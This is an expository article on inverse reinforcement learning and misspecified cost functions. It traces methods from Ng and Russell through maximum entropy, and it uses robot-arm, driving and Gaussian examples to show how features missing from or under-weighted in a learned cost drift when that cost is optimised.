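# Misspecified cost functions learned by inverse reinforcement learning, and the features they neglect

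## Learning a cost function from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what a person wants from a record of what the person does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a function that scores behaviour, and a program searches by trial and error for the behaviour that scores best. The function is called a reward function if higher scores are better, or a cost function if its sign is reversed so that lower scores are better. Writing this function is often hard. A driver, for example, trades speed against comfort and distance to the next car, but few drivers could say exactly how much weight each should get. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), gave driving as an example of such a task and proposed inferring the function from an expert's demonstrations.

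The approach has worked on hard problems. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes an early application in which engineers inferred a pilot's preferences over 24 features of helicopter flight and then trained a remote-controlled helicopter on the result. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) write that the largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

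Copying the demonstrator's movements, which roboticists call behaviour cloning, is simpler than learning a cost function. But a copied movement depends on the situation in which the person made it, and may be useless if the furniture is moved. A cost function can still rank the new options, which is the main reason to learn one. As a result, a program will also optimise the learned cost in situations where nobody demonstrated anything.

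### A cup, a table and a laptop

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a cup of coffee across a table with a laptop on it. A person guides the arm by hand through the task a few times. The person wants the arm to take a short path, keep the cup upright, and keep it clear of the laptop.

Robotics researchers have used versions of this scene for years. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) has separate tasks for keeping a cup upright and for not passing above a laptop. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) open *Robots That Know What to Ask* with a coffee cup and a laptop. *Asking Smarter Questions* (October 2026) still uses the same arm and cup as a test case, and lists eight candidate features, including the distance from a fork.

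A *state* is a description of the scene at one moment, such as the angles of the arm's joints and the positions of the objects. An *action* is a command to the motors. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, possibly with some randomness, and a *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions that results from following it. In the simulation that Merker and colleagues built, a trajectory has 21 waypoints, each a list of 109 numbers. Many papers also *discount* future costs, multiplying a cost t steps in the future by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1, so that later costs count for less. For a task as short as carrying a cup, researchers often leave discounting out, which is the same as setting γ to 1.

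A *feature* is a measurable aspect of behaviour that a cost function can weigh. The features in the running example are path length, tilt of the cup, and closeness to the laptop. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) defines closeness in a typical way, as 0.3 metres minus the horizontal distance between the robot's hand and the laptop, or zero if the hand is more than 0.3 metres away. Closeness is therefore zero over most of the table and increases as the hand nears the laptop.

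The usual cost function is a weighted sum of such features. Writing s for a state, φ for a feature and w for its weight:

c(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + w₃φ₃(s)

The ratio of two weights is the exchange rate between their features. For example, the laptop weight divided by the path-length weight is the extra path length the person would accept to reduce closeness to the laptop by one unit.

This form has a very convenient property. The expected cost of a policy π is the expectation of the discounted sum of c(s) over a trajectory. An expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, and the weights are constants, so they can come out in front:

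J(π) = w₁μ₁(π) + w₂μ₂(π) + w₃μ₃(π)

Here μᵢ(π) is the expected discounted sum of feature i over the trajectory. Papers call it a feature expectation or feature count; *feature total* is a plainer name. Under a linear cost, two policies with the same three feature totals have equal cost whatever the weights are, even if their movements are very different.

Suppose, for example, that only three routes are possible and the person's true weights are 1 for path length, 2 for tilt and 1 for closeness.

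| Route | Path length | Tilt | Closeness to laptop | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight past the laptop | 10 | 1 | 6 | 18 |
| Wide detour | 13 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| Tight detour with a sharp turn | 12 | 3 | 0 | 18 |

The wide detour is best, and a person with these preferences who acts on them will demonstrate it.

### Why the problem has many answers

In the forward problem, the weights are known and a program looks for the behaviour with the lowest cost. The inverse problem is to find weights that make an observed behaviour the lowest-cost choice. Setting every weight to zero always works, because every route then costs nothing and is optimal, including the one the person showed. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the term degeneracy for the general problem that a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour.

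They also described that set exactly. Take a finite set of states, and label the actions so that the demonstrated policy always chooses action a₁. Let P with a subscript stand for the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under a given action, let I be the identity matrix, and let R be the list of rewards for the states. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* recounts, the demonstrated policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

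(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The term (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R is the long-run reward from each state if the demonstrator keeps acting as demonstrated. So the condition requires the demonstrated action to lead, on average, to states at least as good as those reached by any other action. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies this trivially. Multiplying a reward that satisfies the condition by ten, or adding two such rewards together, also produces a reward that satisfies it.

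Ruling out the zero solution leaves most of the ambiguity. With the path-length weight in the table fixed at 1, the wide detour beats the straight route whenever the laptop weight is above 0.5, and it beats the tight detour whenever the tilt weight is above 0.5. A learner can therefore infer from a flawless demonstration of the wide detour only that both weights exceed 0.5. A laptop weight of 0.6 fits the demonstration as well as one of 600, although the two would lead to very different behaviour on a crowded table where the only detour is a long one.

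The problem is worse without a short list of features. Rawat and Rust explain that any reward function can be altered without changing the behaviour it produces, by adding a term that gives a reward for entering a state and subtracts it on leaving. The original and altered functions produce the same behaviour only as long as the environment responds to actions in the same way. In their example, engineers infer a self-driving car's reward from city traffic, and the car then fails on rural roads.

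Demonstrations alone do not determine the reward, so choosing one requires some other criterion. Ng and Russell suggested preferring rewards that separate the demonstrated action from the next best one by as wide a margin as possible, and preferring small rewards that are zero in most states. These are sensible tie-breakers, but the designer chooses them, and they carry no information about the person. The feature list rules out many more rewards, because it leaves only a handful of weights to learn instead of a number for every state and action. It also assumes that the person cares about nothing off the list.

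Control theorists call the same problem *inverse optimal control* and trace it to 1964, when Rudolf Kalman worked out the conditions under which a linear control rule is optimal for a quadratic cost. Levine and Koltun's *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012) and *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treat the term as a synonym for inverse reinforcement learning, but other papers use it differently. *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (2020) reserves it for problems where the optimal policy is given in full, and Arora and Doshi apply it to learning a policy instead of a cost.

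### A model of an imperfect demonstrator

The discussion so far has assumed a demonstrator who always picks the best route. People don't always do so, because their hands shake, their attention slips, and the robot arm is awkward to push around. If a learner assumes perfect optimality, one clumsy demonstration can rule out the true weights. Learners therefore need a *demonstrator model*, an assumed link between what a person wants and what the person does.

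The standard one makes better trajectories exponentially more likely. If C(τ) is the cost of trajectory τ, then

P(τ) = exp(−β C(τ)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(−β C) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, brought this form into the field. The reasoning behind the name is that, among all the ways of spreading probability that agree with the demonstrator's feature totals, one should pick the most spread out, since any other would build in a pattern that the data do not require.

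The number β sets how closely the person's choices track cost. In the three-route example, the wide detour has a cost 3 lower than either alternative. At β = 0, cost has no influence and each route has a one-in-three chance. The person takes the wide detour about 69 percent of the time at β = 0.5, about 91 percent at β = 1, and more than 99 percent at β = 2. As β grows without limit, the model approaches the perfect optimiser. Levine and Koltun point out that, for a fixed β, the modelled expert is nearly deterministic when the stakes are high and close to random when the options are about equally good, which is at least roughly how people behave.

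Noise of this kind helps with the zero-cost problem because it lets a learner compare candidate weights by how probable they make the demonstrations. Under a cost of zero, all three routes are equally likely, so five demonstrations in a row of the wide detour have a probability of 1 in 243. Under the true weights and β = 1, the same five demonstrations have a probability of about 62 percent.

Doubling all the weights and halving β leaves every probability unchanged, so values of β can be compared across different sets of weights only if the scale of the weights is fixed. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) fixes it by constraining the weight vector to length one.

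Economists independently arrived at the same formula in models of how people choose among a few options, but they interpret it differently. On their reading, as Rawat and Rust describe it, the person always chooses the best option, and the choices look random because the observer cannot see, and so does not model, everything the person responds to. On this reading, β does not measure clumsiness. The interpretation also rests on the strong assumption that the hidden influences are drawn afresh at each step. A laptop missing from the observer's model would violate that assumption because it stays in place, and a person who wants to avoid it will push the arm the same way at every waypoint near it, in every demonstration.

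### Two ways to neglect a feature

The *learned cost* is the cost function this procedure produces, and the *true cost* is the one the person holds. A *neglected feature* is one that the person cares about but that gets no weight, or far too little, in the learned cost. A feature can become neglected in two ways.

The feature may be *missing* from the learner's list altogether. Bobu and colleagues give their simulated arm three features (efficiency, distance from the table and closeness to a laptop), then show it a demonstration that also keeps the cup away from the person's body. No setting of the three weights can express that preference. More demonstrations do not help, because the learner has no feature that represents what they have in common.

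A feature may also be on the list but *under-demonstrated*, meaning that the demonstrations don't determine its weight. Merker and colleagues describe a person who is so busy keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions that the arm passes the laptop at a different distance each time. The person cares about the laptop, but the data look the same as if they didn't. Merker and colleagues model this by giving each feature its own β, a measure of how much care the person took over that feature. Only the product of a feature's β and its weight affects the probabilities, and that product is zero if either factor is zero.

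Careless demonstrations are only one cause of a misspecified cost function. If the laptop stood in a far corner in every session, closeness to it would be zero on every sensible route. Its weight would then have no effect on the cost of those routes, so the demonstrations could not show what the weight should be. Better demonstrations of the same scene would not help, so somebody would have to move the laptop closer to the routes.

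Both kinds of neglect concern what the learner can find out about features, but a learner can also go wrong because of its model of the demonstrator. The person guiding the arm might stand at an awkward angle, misjudge depth, and regularly take the cup closer to the laptop than intended. Even if the list of features is complete and the true weights are among the candidates, a learner that assumes errors have no consistent direction will take the short distance as a preference and set the laptop weight too low. Levine and Koltun describe a similar case, in which a driver takes every turn perfectly on a needlessly long route. A method that assumes the whole route is optimal will try to fit a cost function under which that route is best. A learning method is *misspecified* if its assumptions about either the features or the demonstrator exclude the truth.

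A missing feature and a poor model of human error are hard to tell apart from the data alone, since each can look like the other. When Bobu and colleagues ran the demonstration that kept the cup away from the person's body, the movement was a computed optimum with no noise, yet the learner assigned most of the probability to the lowest values of β, as if the movement had been close to random. They also warn of a milder and probably more common case, in which the listed features explain a movement fairly well and the effect of the missing one looks like slight noise. The distinction matters in practice because each failure needs its own repair, either a longer feature list or a better model of human error.

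Either failure can leave the arm with a learned cost that puts reasonable weights on path length and tilt but none on closeness to the laptop. A planner then searches for the movement that minimizes this cost, without taking distance from the laptop into account.

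## 2000 to 2010: matching the demonstrator's feature totals

Ng and Russell's 2000 paper showed that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and it offered only rules of thumb for choosing among them. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng showed that a learner can do as well as the demonstrator without making that choice. They looked for a policy with the same feature totals as the demonstrator's instead of trying to recover the demonstrator's weights. This approach is known as *feature matching*.

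### Why matched totals are enough

Abbeel and Ng work with rewards, so a feature the person dislikes gets a negative weight. They scale every feature to lie between 0 and 1. They assume that the true reward in state s is w·φ(s), the weighted sum of the features, and that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The expected total reward of a policy π is then w·μ(π), where μ(π) is the list of its feature totals. Let μ_E be the expert's list, and suppose the learner finds a policy whose list lies within a distance ε of it. Then

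|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The bars ‖ ‖ stand for the length of a list treated as a vector. The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and the second holds because weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1 form a vector of length at most 1.

A learner that matches the demonstrator's feature totals earns the same reward as the demonstrator under every permitted weight vector w, so it never needs to know the right one. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly". Their guarantee covers only the matched behaviour, not any weights found along the way.

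### The algorithm, step by step

To find a matching policy, the learner runs a loop:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature totals.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, that give the expert the largest lead over the best policy found so far. This lead is the margin.
3. If the margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, find the optimal policy for those weights by ordinary reinforcement learning, add it to the collection, and go back to step 2.

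In the example of the three routes across the table, a careless person might push the arm straight past the laptop in half of the sessions and around the wide detour in the other half. The person's average totals would be 11.5 for path length, 1 for tilt and 3 for closeness. Suppose the learner starts with the straight route, whose totals are 10, 1 and 6. The person's paths are on average longer than that route and stay further from the laptop, so the weights with the largest margin are about 0.45 for path length, 0 for tilt and −0.89 for closeness. The best route under these weights is the wide detour, with totals of 13, 1 and 0. The person's totals are halfway between those of the two routes, so no weights can score them above both, and the loop stops with a margin of zero.

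Neither route matches the person's feature totals, because the straight one has too much closeness and the wide one too much path length. A policy that is optimal for one set of weights tends to overshoot the expert on some features, because it goes as far as it can in the direction those weights favour. Abbeel and Ng match the totals by mixing policies. The learner flips a coin once, at the start of each trajectory, and follows the chosen policy to the end. A fair coin between the two routes gives average totals of 11.5, 1 and 3, and an average true cost of 16.5, the same as the person's.

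The only weights the learner optimised in this example reward long paths, although the person dislikes them. If a wandering route of length 30 had been available, the learner would have picked it in step 4, and the next round would have given path length a negative weight. The loop relies on such corrections, so an engineer who stopped early and kept the latest weights would have no guarantee.

Abbeel and Ng also offer an alternative to mixing, in which the designer looks through the policies and picks an acceptable one. At least one of them is sure to do nearly as well as the expert, and the designer has to examine at most k + 1 policies, where k is the number of features. Unlike random mixing, inspection lets the designer reject a policy for any reason, including a reason that is missing from the feature list.

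### A grid and a highway

The first test was a simulated grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions. Each region had its own feature, and about one region in ten carried a reward. Moves failed 30 percent of the time and sent the agent in a random direction. Abbeel and Ng compared their method with three ways of copying the expert's actions. Their method came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the copying methods needed. However, they scored it by the best of the policies it produced, and identifying that policy requires knowing the true reward.

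The theory asks for much more data than the experiment did. With k features, it is sufficient to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

demonstrations for the result to hold with probability 1 − δ. For 64 features, a discount of 0.99, an error of 5 on a scale where the largest possible total reward is 100, and 95 percent confidence, this comes to about 400,000 demonstrations. The formula covers the worst case, and the grid was evidently much easier.

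The second test used a driving simulator. One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately bad. The learner had 15 features, which recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. After 30 rounds, the researchers picked a policy by inspection. The table gives some feature totals for three of the styles, scaled so that the lane figures are shares of driving time.

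| Style | Collisions: teacher, learner | Middle lane: teacher, learner | Right lane: teacher, learner | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice (avoid cars, prefer the right lane) | 0.0000, 0.0001 | 0.203, 0.229 | 0.598, 0.604 | −0.077 |
| Nasty (hit as many cars as possible) | 0.117, 0.133 | 0.467, 0.320 | 0.470, 0.576 | 0.234 |
| Middle lane (ignore other cars) | 0.060, 0.054 | 1.000, 1.000 | 0.000, 0.000 | 0.009 |

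The learner reproduced every driving style recognisably, and most of the weights make sense. With the nasty driver, the learner overshot because it used one policy instead of a mixture. It hit other cars about 14 percent more often than the teacher did and spent much less time in the middle lane. Nobody specified a true reward for these drives, so the experiment measures resemblance to the teacher and cannot show whether the learner missed something the teacher cared about.

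### When the true reward lies outside the features

Abbeel and Ng considered features that fail to capture the whole reward. They write that the algorithm "still enjoys a graceful degradation of performance", and that the loss is at most proportional to the largest error in the reward. They don't state the constant of proportionality, which matters a great deal.

Suppose the true reward is w·φ(s) + r(s), where the residual r(s) is the part that the features cannot express and is never larger than e in either direction. Over a whole trajectory, the discounted residuals add up to at most

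e + γe + γ²e + … = e/(1 − γ)

If two policies have identical feature totals, the w·φ part of their reward is the same and cancels out. One policy may collect the largest possible residual, +e/(1 − γ), and the other the smallest, −e/(1 − γ), so their total rewards can differ by as much as 2e/(1 − γ). Syed and Schapire include this term in the guarantee for their method in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007).

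With γ = 0.99, the term equals 200e. If rewards never exceed 1 per step, the largest possible total discounted reward is 100. A residual of e = 0.01 then allows a loss of at most 2, which most engineers could accept, but a residual of 0.3 allows a loss of up to 60.

The loss can be that large. Suppose that holding the cup over the laptop has a true cost of 0.6 per step, and that no listed feature distinguishes being over the laptop from being clear of it. The closest fit using the listed features is a cost of 0.3 everywhere, which is wrong by 0.3 in both situations. If the person always keeps the cup clear of the laptop, a policy with the same total on every listed feature could still hold it over the laptop at every step, for a loss of 0.6 × 100 = 60.

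The claim of graceful degradation is therefore correct for small omissions, which have small effects, but it guarantees little once an important feature is missing. An engineer cannot check which case applies, because computing e requires the true reward. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) introduced *teaching risk*, a quantity that gives a condition under which matching stays near-optimal despite missing features, but it also depends on the true reward.

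### Doing better than the demonstrator

Syed and Schapire objected to feature matching for a different reason. A learner that matches the expert's totals performs about as well as the expert, even when the expert performs badly. If the expert drives into other cars by mistake, the learner will too.

Their remedy was to assume that the designer knows the sign of each feature's weight. In their driving simulator, speed is good, and collisions and driving on the grass are bad. They define each feature so that more of it is better, which makes every weight zero or positive, and let the weights add up to 1. They then treat learning as a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent picks the weights that make this policy look worst compared with the expert:

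v = max over π of min over w of [w·μ(π) − w·μ_E]

The opponent's best move is to put all the weight on the feature where the learner trails the expert most, or leads by least. The learner can always secure v = 0 by copying the expert. If v is positive, the learner beats the expert on every feature, and so under any weights the designer's assumption allows.

Syed and Schapire solve the game by starting with equal weights on the features and finding the best policy for those weights. They then shift weight towards the features on which this policy did poorly relative to the expert, and repeat. The final answer is an even mixture of all the policies found. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of features, much more slowly than in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

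In one experiment, the expert drove at full speed, was indifferent to collisions, and had 1.1 of them per second. Feature matching reproduced that rate, while Syed and Schapire's method learned to drive just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. Another expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. Feature matching copied this driver's 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road events per second, while Syed and Schapire's method learned to drive at medium speed without hitting cars or leaving the road. It learned the same behavior when it had no expert to observe.

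The last result shows how much of the improvement came from the designer knowing the signs. Syed and Schapire note that a designer who is unsure of a sign can list both the feature and its negative, but doing this for every feature forces v to zero, and the learner goes back to copying the demonstrator. Their method also loses some of the accidental protection that copying provides. Suppose a driver goes slowly because a passenger gets carsick, and passenger comfort is not on the list. A learner that matches the driver's speed will still keep the car slow, but one given only the information that speed is good has reason to drive faster.

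A year later, Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, showed that there is no need to pick a policy at random at the start of each trajectory. For each state and action, they average the expected number of discounted visits over the policies in the mixture. Dividing each average by the state's total over all actions gives the action probabilities of a single randomised policy with the same feature totals.

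Writing the whole game as one linear program made it much faster to solve but gave worse policies when the expert was poor. In a test with randomly drawn true weights, an expert who cared only about speed scored 8.25 on average. The linear program's policy scored 8.84 and the older game-playing method's policy scored 9.83, even though both methods had the same theoretical guarantee.

### Choosing among the matches

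Many policies can have the same feature totals, and Abbeel and Ng's method gives no rule for choosing among them. Ziebart and colleagues resolved this ambiguity in 2008 with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Its exponential model is the most spread-out distribution that matches the demonstrator's feature totals.

The weights come from raising the probability of the demonstrations. In the cost form that Ziebart and colleagues use in a short early account, and with β = 1, the log-probability of a trajectory τ is −w·f(τ) − log Z, where f(τ) is its list of feature totals. Differentiating with respect to the weight of feature i, and averaging over the demonstrations, gives

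gradient = (learner's expected total of feature i) − (demonstrated total of feature i)

If the learner's current model produces paths that come closer to the laptop than the demonstrator's, the gap between their closeness totals is positive, and the learner raises the cost of closeness. When the gap is zero for every feature, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies.

In the table's example, if the person follows the exponential model with true cost weights of 1, 2 and 1, closeness averages about 0.27 over many sessions. A learner that starts with the right weights for path length and tilt but zero for the laptop predicts that the person will take the straight route 95 percent of the time, with an average closeness of 5.7. The learner raises the laptop weight to reduce this gap of about 5.4, which closes when the weight reaches 1.

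If closeness is removed from the learner's list, the learner can still match the totals for path length and tilt. On this table it matches them exactly, with a cost weight of 1 on tilt and −1 on path length, and every route has the same probability as in the person's own behaviour. But the negative weight wrongly represents the detours around the laptop as a preference for long paths. In Abbeel and Ng's loop, a later round could correct such a mistake, but here every measured gap is already zero, so no correction will follow.

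*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) derives the weights another way, by maximising entropy subject to the constraint that the learner's total for each feature equals the demonstrator's. Each feature's constraint has a Lagrange multiplier, a number that sets the penalty for violating it. These multipliers are the reward weights, so a feature left off the list has no constraint and therefore no weight.

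Gleave and Toyer also explain a flaw in the 2008 version. When actions have random outcomes, spreading probability over whole trajectories rewards the learner for randomness in the world as well as in its own choices. This biases it towards risky actions. Ziebart's later version counts only the randomness in the choices, and the two versions are equivalent when outcomes are certain.

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on a road network, where outcomes are close enough to certain. They recorded 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles, and described each road segment by 22 features such as road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the remaining 7,403 from each trip's start and destination.

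| Method | Average share of route distance predicted | Trips with at least 90 percent of distance predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Exponential model applied to each turn separately | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum-margin planning, an earlier method, searches for a cost function under which the demonstrated route has a lower cost than every alternative by a clear margin, and it works poorly when drivers are inconsistent. Maximum entropy did best, though it still missed a substantial part of the route on nearly half of the trips. Noise and differences between drivers may each explain some of these errors. Missing features probably explain some too, because the feature list did not include time of day or weather, and the researchers mention drivers who avoid a road only at rush hour. The results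 do not separate these causes.

To predict a route, Ziebart and colleagues took the most likely path, which is the one with the lowest learned cost. This is a sensible way to recommend a route, but the guarantee for the whole distribution of matched behaviour does not extend to its most likely path.

### Where the features come from

Syed, Bowling and Schapire wrote that rewards are hard to describe exactly but that "it is usually easy to specify what the rewards must depend on", which was the working assumption of these years. For driving, they suggested speed, the positions of other cars and the terrain. Abbeel and Ng thought the assumption mild as long as the list of features was rich enough, and pointed out that a separate feature for every state-action pair can express any reward.

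Giving each state-action pair its own feature would defeat the purpose of having features. Abbeel and Ng's grid would need 65,536 features instead of 64, and the sufficient number of demonstrations would grow more than a thousandfold. The learner also couldn't apply what it learned in one state to another.

In *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, first presented in 2007, Neu and Szepesvári (2012) objected that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm needs precise knowledge of the features, which is "not a realistic assumption". Even the features' scales matter, because the algorithm measures an ordinary distance between lists of totals. Recording a feature in centimetres instead of metres makes errors in it count a hundred times as much. Neu and Szepesvári instead adjusted the reward until the resulting policy chose the same actions as the expert in the states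 the expert visited. They found this more reliable in two artificial problems, including when the features were only roughly right.

*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) describes a method for building features automatically. It starts from a large collection of simple component features and joins the relevant ones with logical operations. A rule such as "do not speed near police cars" needs such a combination, because a weighted sum of speed and closeness to police penalises each separately. On a simulated highway, a law-abiding expert had an average speed of 2.41, compared with 2.31 for this method and 1.05 for Abbeel and Ng's, which matched a random policy.

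Levine and colleagues also tested a boosting method from 2007, which trains classifiers to distinguish the expert's path from the learner's current best path, then adds those classifiers as new features. It performed poorly with many irrelevant features. When they started it with a single relevant speed feature, the car matched the law-abiding expert's average speed to three decimal places but sometimes sped in the right lane, which this expert did not do.

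Feature construction removes the need to guess the right combinations, but a designer still has to supply the components. If no component detects the laptop, no combination of the others will reliably substitute for one that does. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popovic and Koltun (2011) went on to introduce a method that learns nonlinear relationships between features and reward and estimates each feature's relevance, but it also starts from a given set of features. Methods that train neural networks to learn new features from human input came later.

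The assumption that the true reward belongs to the class of rewards the learner considers has lasted much longer than the algorithms of this period. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) studies experts whose behaviour no policy available to the learner can reproduce, but it still makes this assumption.

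## How a neglected feature drifts when the learned cost is optimised

The guarantees of the 2000s hold if the person's true cost is a weighted sum of features on the learner's list. Real lists tend to omit some of those features. Rawat and Rust write that "features inevitably miss factors the expert cared about".

How a neglected feature drifts depends on how it relates to the listed ones. If the listed features do not constrain it, the planner sets its value arbitrarily (*indifference*). If lowering a listed feature raises the neglected one, the neglected feature gets worse as the planner improves (*trade-off*). If the two moved together in the demonstrations, the listed feature may absorb the neglected one's weight. This *borrowed weight* can protect the neglected feature as long as the two keep moving together.

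### Indifference

Suppose two routes across the table both have length 10 and tilt 1, but one passes over the laptop and the other stays clear of it. If the learned cost gives no weight to closeness to the laptop, the two routes have the same cost. The arm's route then depends on details such as the planner's initial guess or the order in which it lists the options. A small change to the software could switch the arm from one route to the other without changing the learned cost.

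Ties of this kind also make experiments hard to interpret. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) studies agents rewarded for satisfying a task specification written in formal logic. If researchers delete a requirement from the specification, any policy certain to satisfy the full version also satisfies the shorter one, so training on either version can produce the same policy. If the two runs produce different policies, the difference may come only from how ties were broken. Similarly, a single run in which the arm avoids the laptop is no evidence that the learned cost protects the laptop.

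### Trade-offs

Routes tie on the learned cost only by coincidence, or when the neglected feature has little to do with the listed ones. More often, optimising the listed features also changes the neglected one. In the earlier example of three routes, if the learner got its weights of 1 for path length and 2 for tilt from sessions in which the laptop stood in a far corner, and somebody then moves the laptop to the middle of the table, the learned cost is 12 for the straight route, 15 for the wide detour and 18 for the tight detour. The planner picks the straight route, which is three units shorter than the wide detour but raises closeness from 0 to 6, so the true cost is 18 instead of 15.

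The learned cost neither rewards nor penalises being near the laptop, so the planner takes the shortest path across the table, which happens to pass close to it. Because the layout of the table causes this, running the planner again or using a better one will give the same result.

### Borrowed weight

In the three-route example, the maximum-entropy learner without closeness as a feature matched the person's choices exactly by giving tilt a weight of 1 and path length a weight of −1, as if the person liked long paths. If a wandering route of length 30 and tilt 1 then becomes available, its learned cost is −29, compared with −12 for the wide detour. The planner will choose the wandering route, which has a true cost of at least 32.

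In this example, a wrong explanation fits the demonstrations as well as the right one, so a good fit is weak evidence that the learner has found the right feature. This matters because Arora and Doshi, in their survey, define inverse reinforcement learning with incomplete features as the search for the features and function that best explain the demonstrations.

Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, show the problem in a laptop scene. When a person drags the robot's arm away from a laptop, the movement also takes the arm away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. The person could have meant any of these. In one simulated test, they put a cup that the robot did not need to avoid beside the laptop, then trained several models on movements that led the arm away from both. All the models assigned the cost to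 the area where the laptop and cup had first stood, rather than to the laptop itself, so the learned cost is useless once the laptop moves.

Ngui and colleagues propose replaying the robot's motion unchanged while a person moves the objects, so that path length and posture stay fixed and can't explain the edit. From these edits, a model that measures the arm's position relative to each object learned a cost close to the true one. Models that had to learn these relations assigned high cost to too wide an area, and an older method could not link the cost to the laptop at all. Ngui and colleagues generated the edits themselves, so we don't yet know whether ordinary users' edits would be as clean.

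A learned reward can also put weight on an action. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe doctors who give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the records leave out blood pressure, a standard learner may infer that B is better for every patient and that doctors make a mistake a quarter of the time. A policy that optimises this reward would give B to everyone. It would agree with the doctors in 75 percent of cases and be wrong for exactly the patients who needed A.

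Statisticians call the underlying error omitted-variable bias. If a regression leaves out a variable that affects the outcome, the coefficients of correlated variables absorb part of its effect. Benac and colleagues place their work in that tradition. In inverse reinforcement learning, however, a planner then acts on the biased coefficients, and its actions can change the correlations that produced them.

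### Illustration: two Gaussian features

A small invented example shows how much a neglected feature drifts. It uses a version of the maximum-entropy model, found in *MEReQ* (2024), with a base distribution p₀ that describes how often each trajectory would occur if cost played no part:

P(τ) ∝ p₀(τ) · exp(−C(τ))

Suppose that under p₀ the totals of two features, f₁ and f₂, are Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ = −0.6. They are measured relative to their usual level, so they can be negative. The person's true cost is w₁f₁ + w₂f₂, with both weights equal to 1. Multiplying a Gaussian by an exponential of this kind shifts its means and leaves its spread alone. The demonstrator's means are

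f₁: −(w₁ + ρw₂) = −0.4

f₂: −(ρw₁ + w₂) = −0.4

The demonstrator lowers both features, but by less than it could if they did not conflict. The average true cost is −0.8, compared with 0 without optimisation.

A learner given only f₁ fits a single weight v. This weight gives f₁ a mean of −v, so v = 0.4 matches the demonstrator's mean. The true weight is 1, but the fitted weight is smaller because the conflict with f₂ made the demonstrator lower f₁ less. Because the features are correlated, optimising the learned cost raises the mean of f₂ to −ρv = +0.24, whereas the demonstrator lowered it to −0.4. The learner's average true cost is −0.16.

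The gap in f₂ is 0.24 − (−0.4) = 0.64. To see where this number comes from, substitute v = w₁ + ρw₂ into the learner's mean for f₂, which gives −ρw₁ − ρ²w₂. Subtracting the demonstrator's mean leaves

gap = (1 − ρ²) · w₂

The factor 1 − ρ² is the *conditional variance* of f₂, the variance that remains once f₁ is known. Matching f₁ brings along the part of f₂ that f₁ predicts, and the learner loses the demonstrator's effort on the rest. Changing only the correlation gives all three kinds of drift:

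| Correlation | Learned weight on f₁ | Demonstrator's f₂ | Learner's f₂ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 (trade-off) | 0.4 | −0.4 | +0.24 | 0.64 |
| 0 (indifference) | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| +0.6 (borrowed weight) | 1.6 | −1.6 | −0.96 | 0.64 |

The gap is largest when the features are unrelated, because matching f₁ then has no effect on f₂. When they are positively correlated, 0.6 of the learned weight of 1.6 on f₁ is due to f₂, and this extra weight keeps f₂ well below its usual level.

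So far the learner has only matched the demonstrator. To optimise harder, multiply its weight by a factor λ. The mean of f₁ becomes −λv and the mean of f₂ becomes −ρλv, so the true cost is

−λv(w₁ + ρw₂) = −λv²

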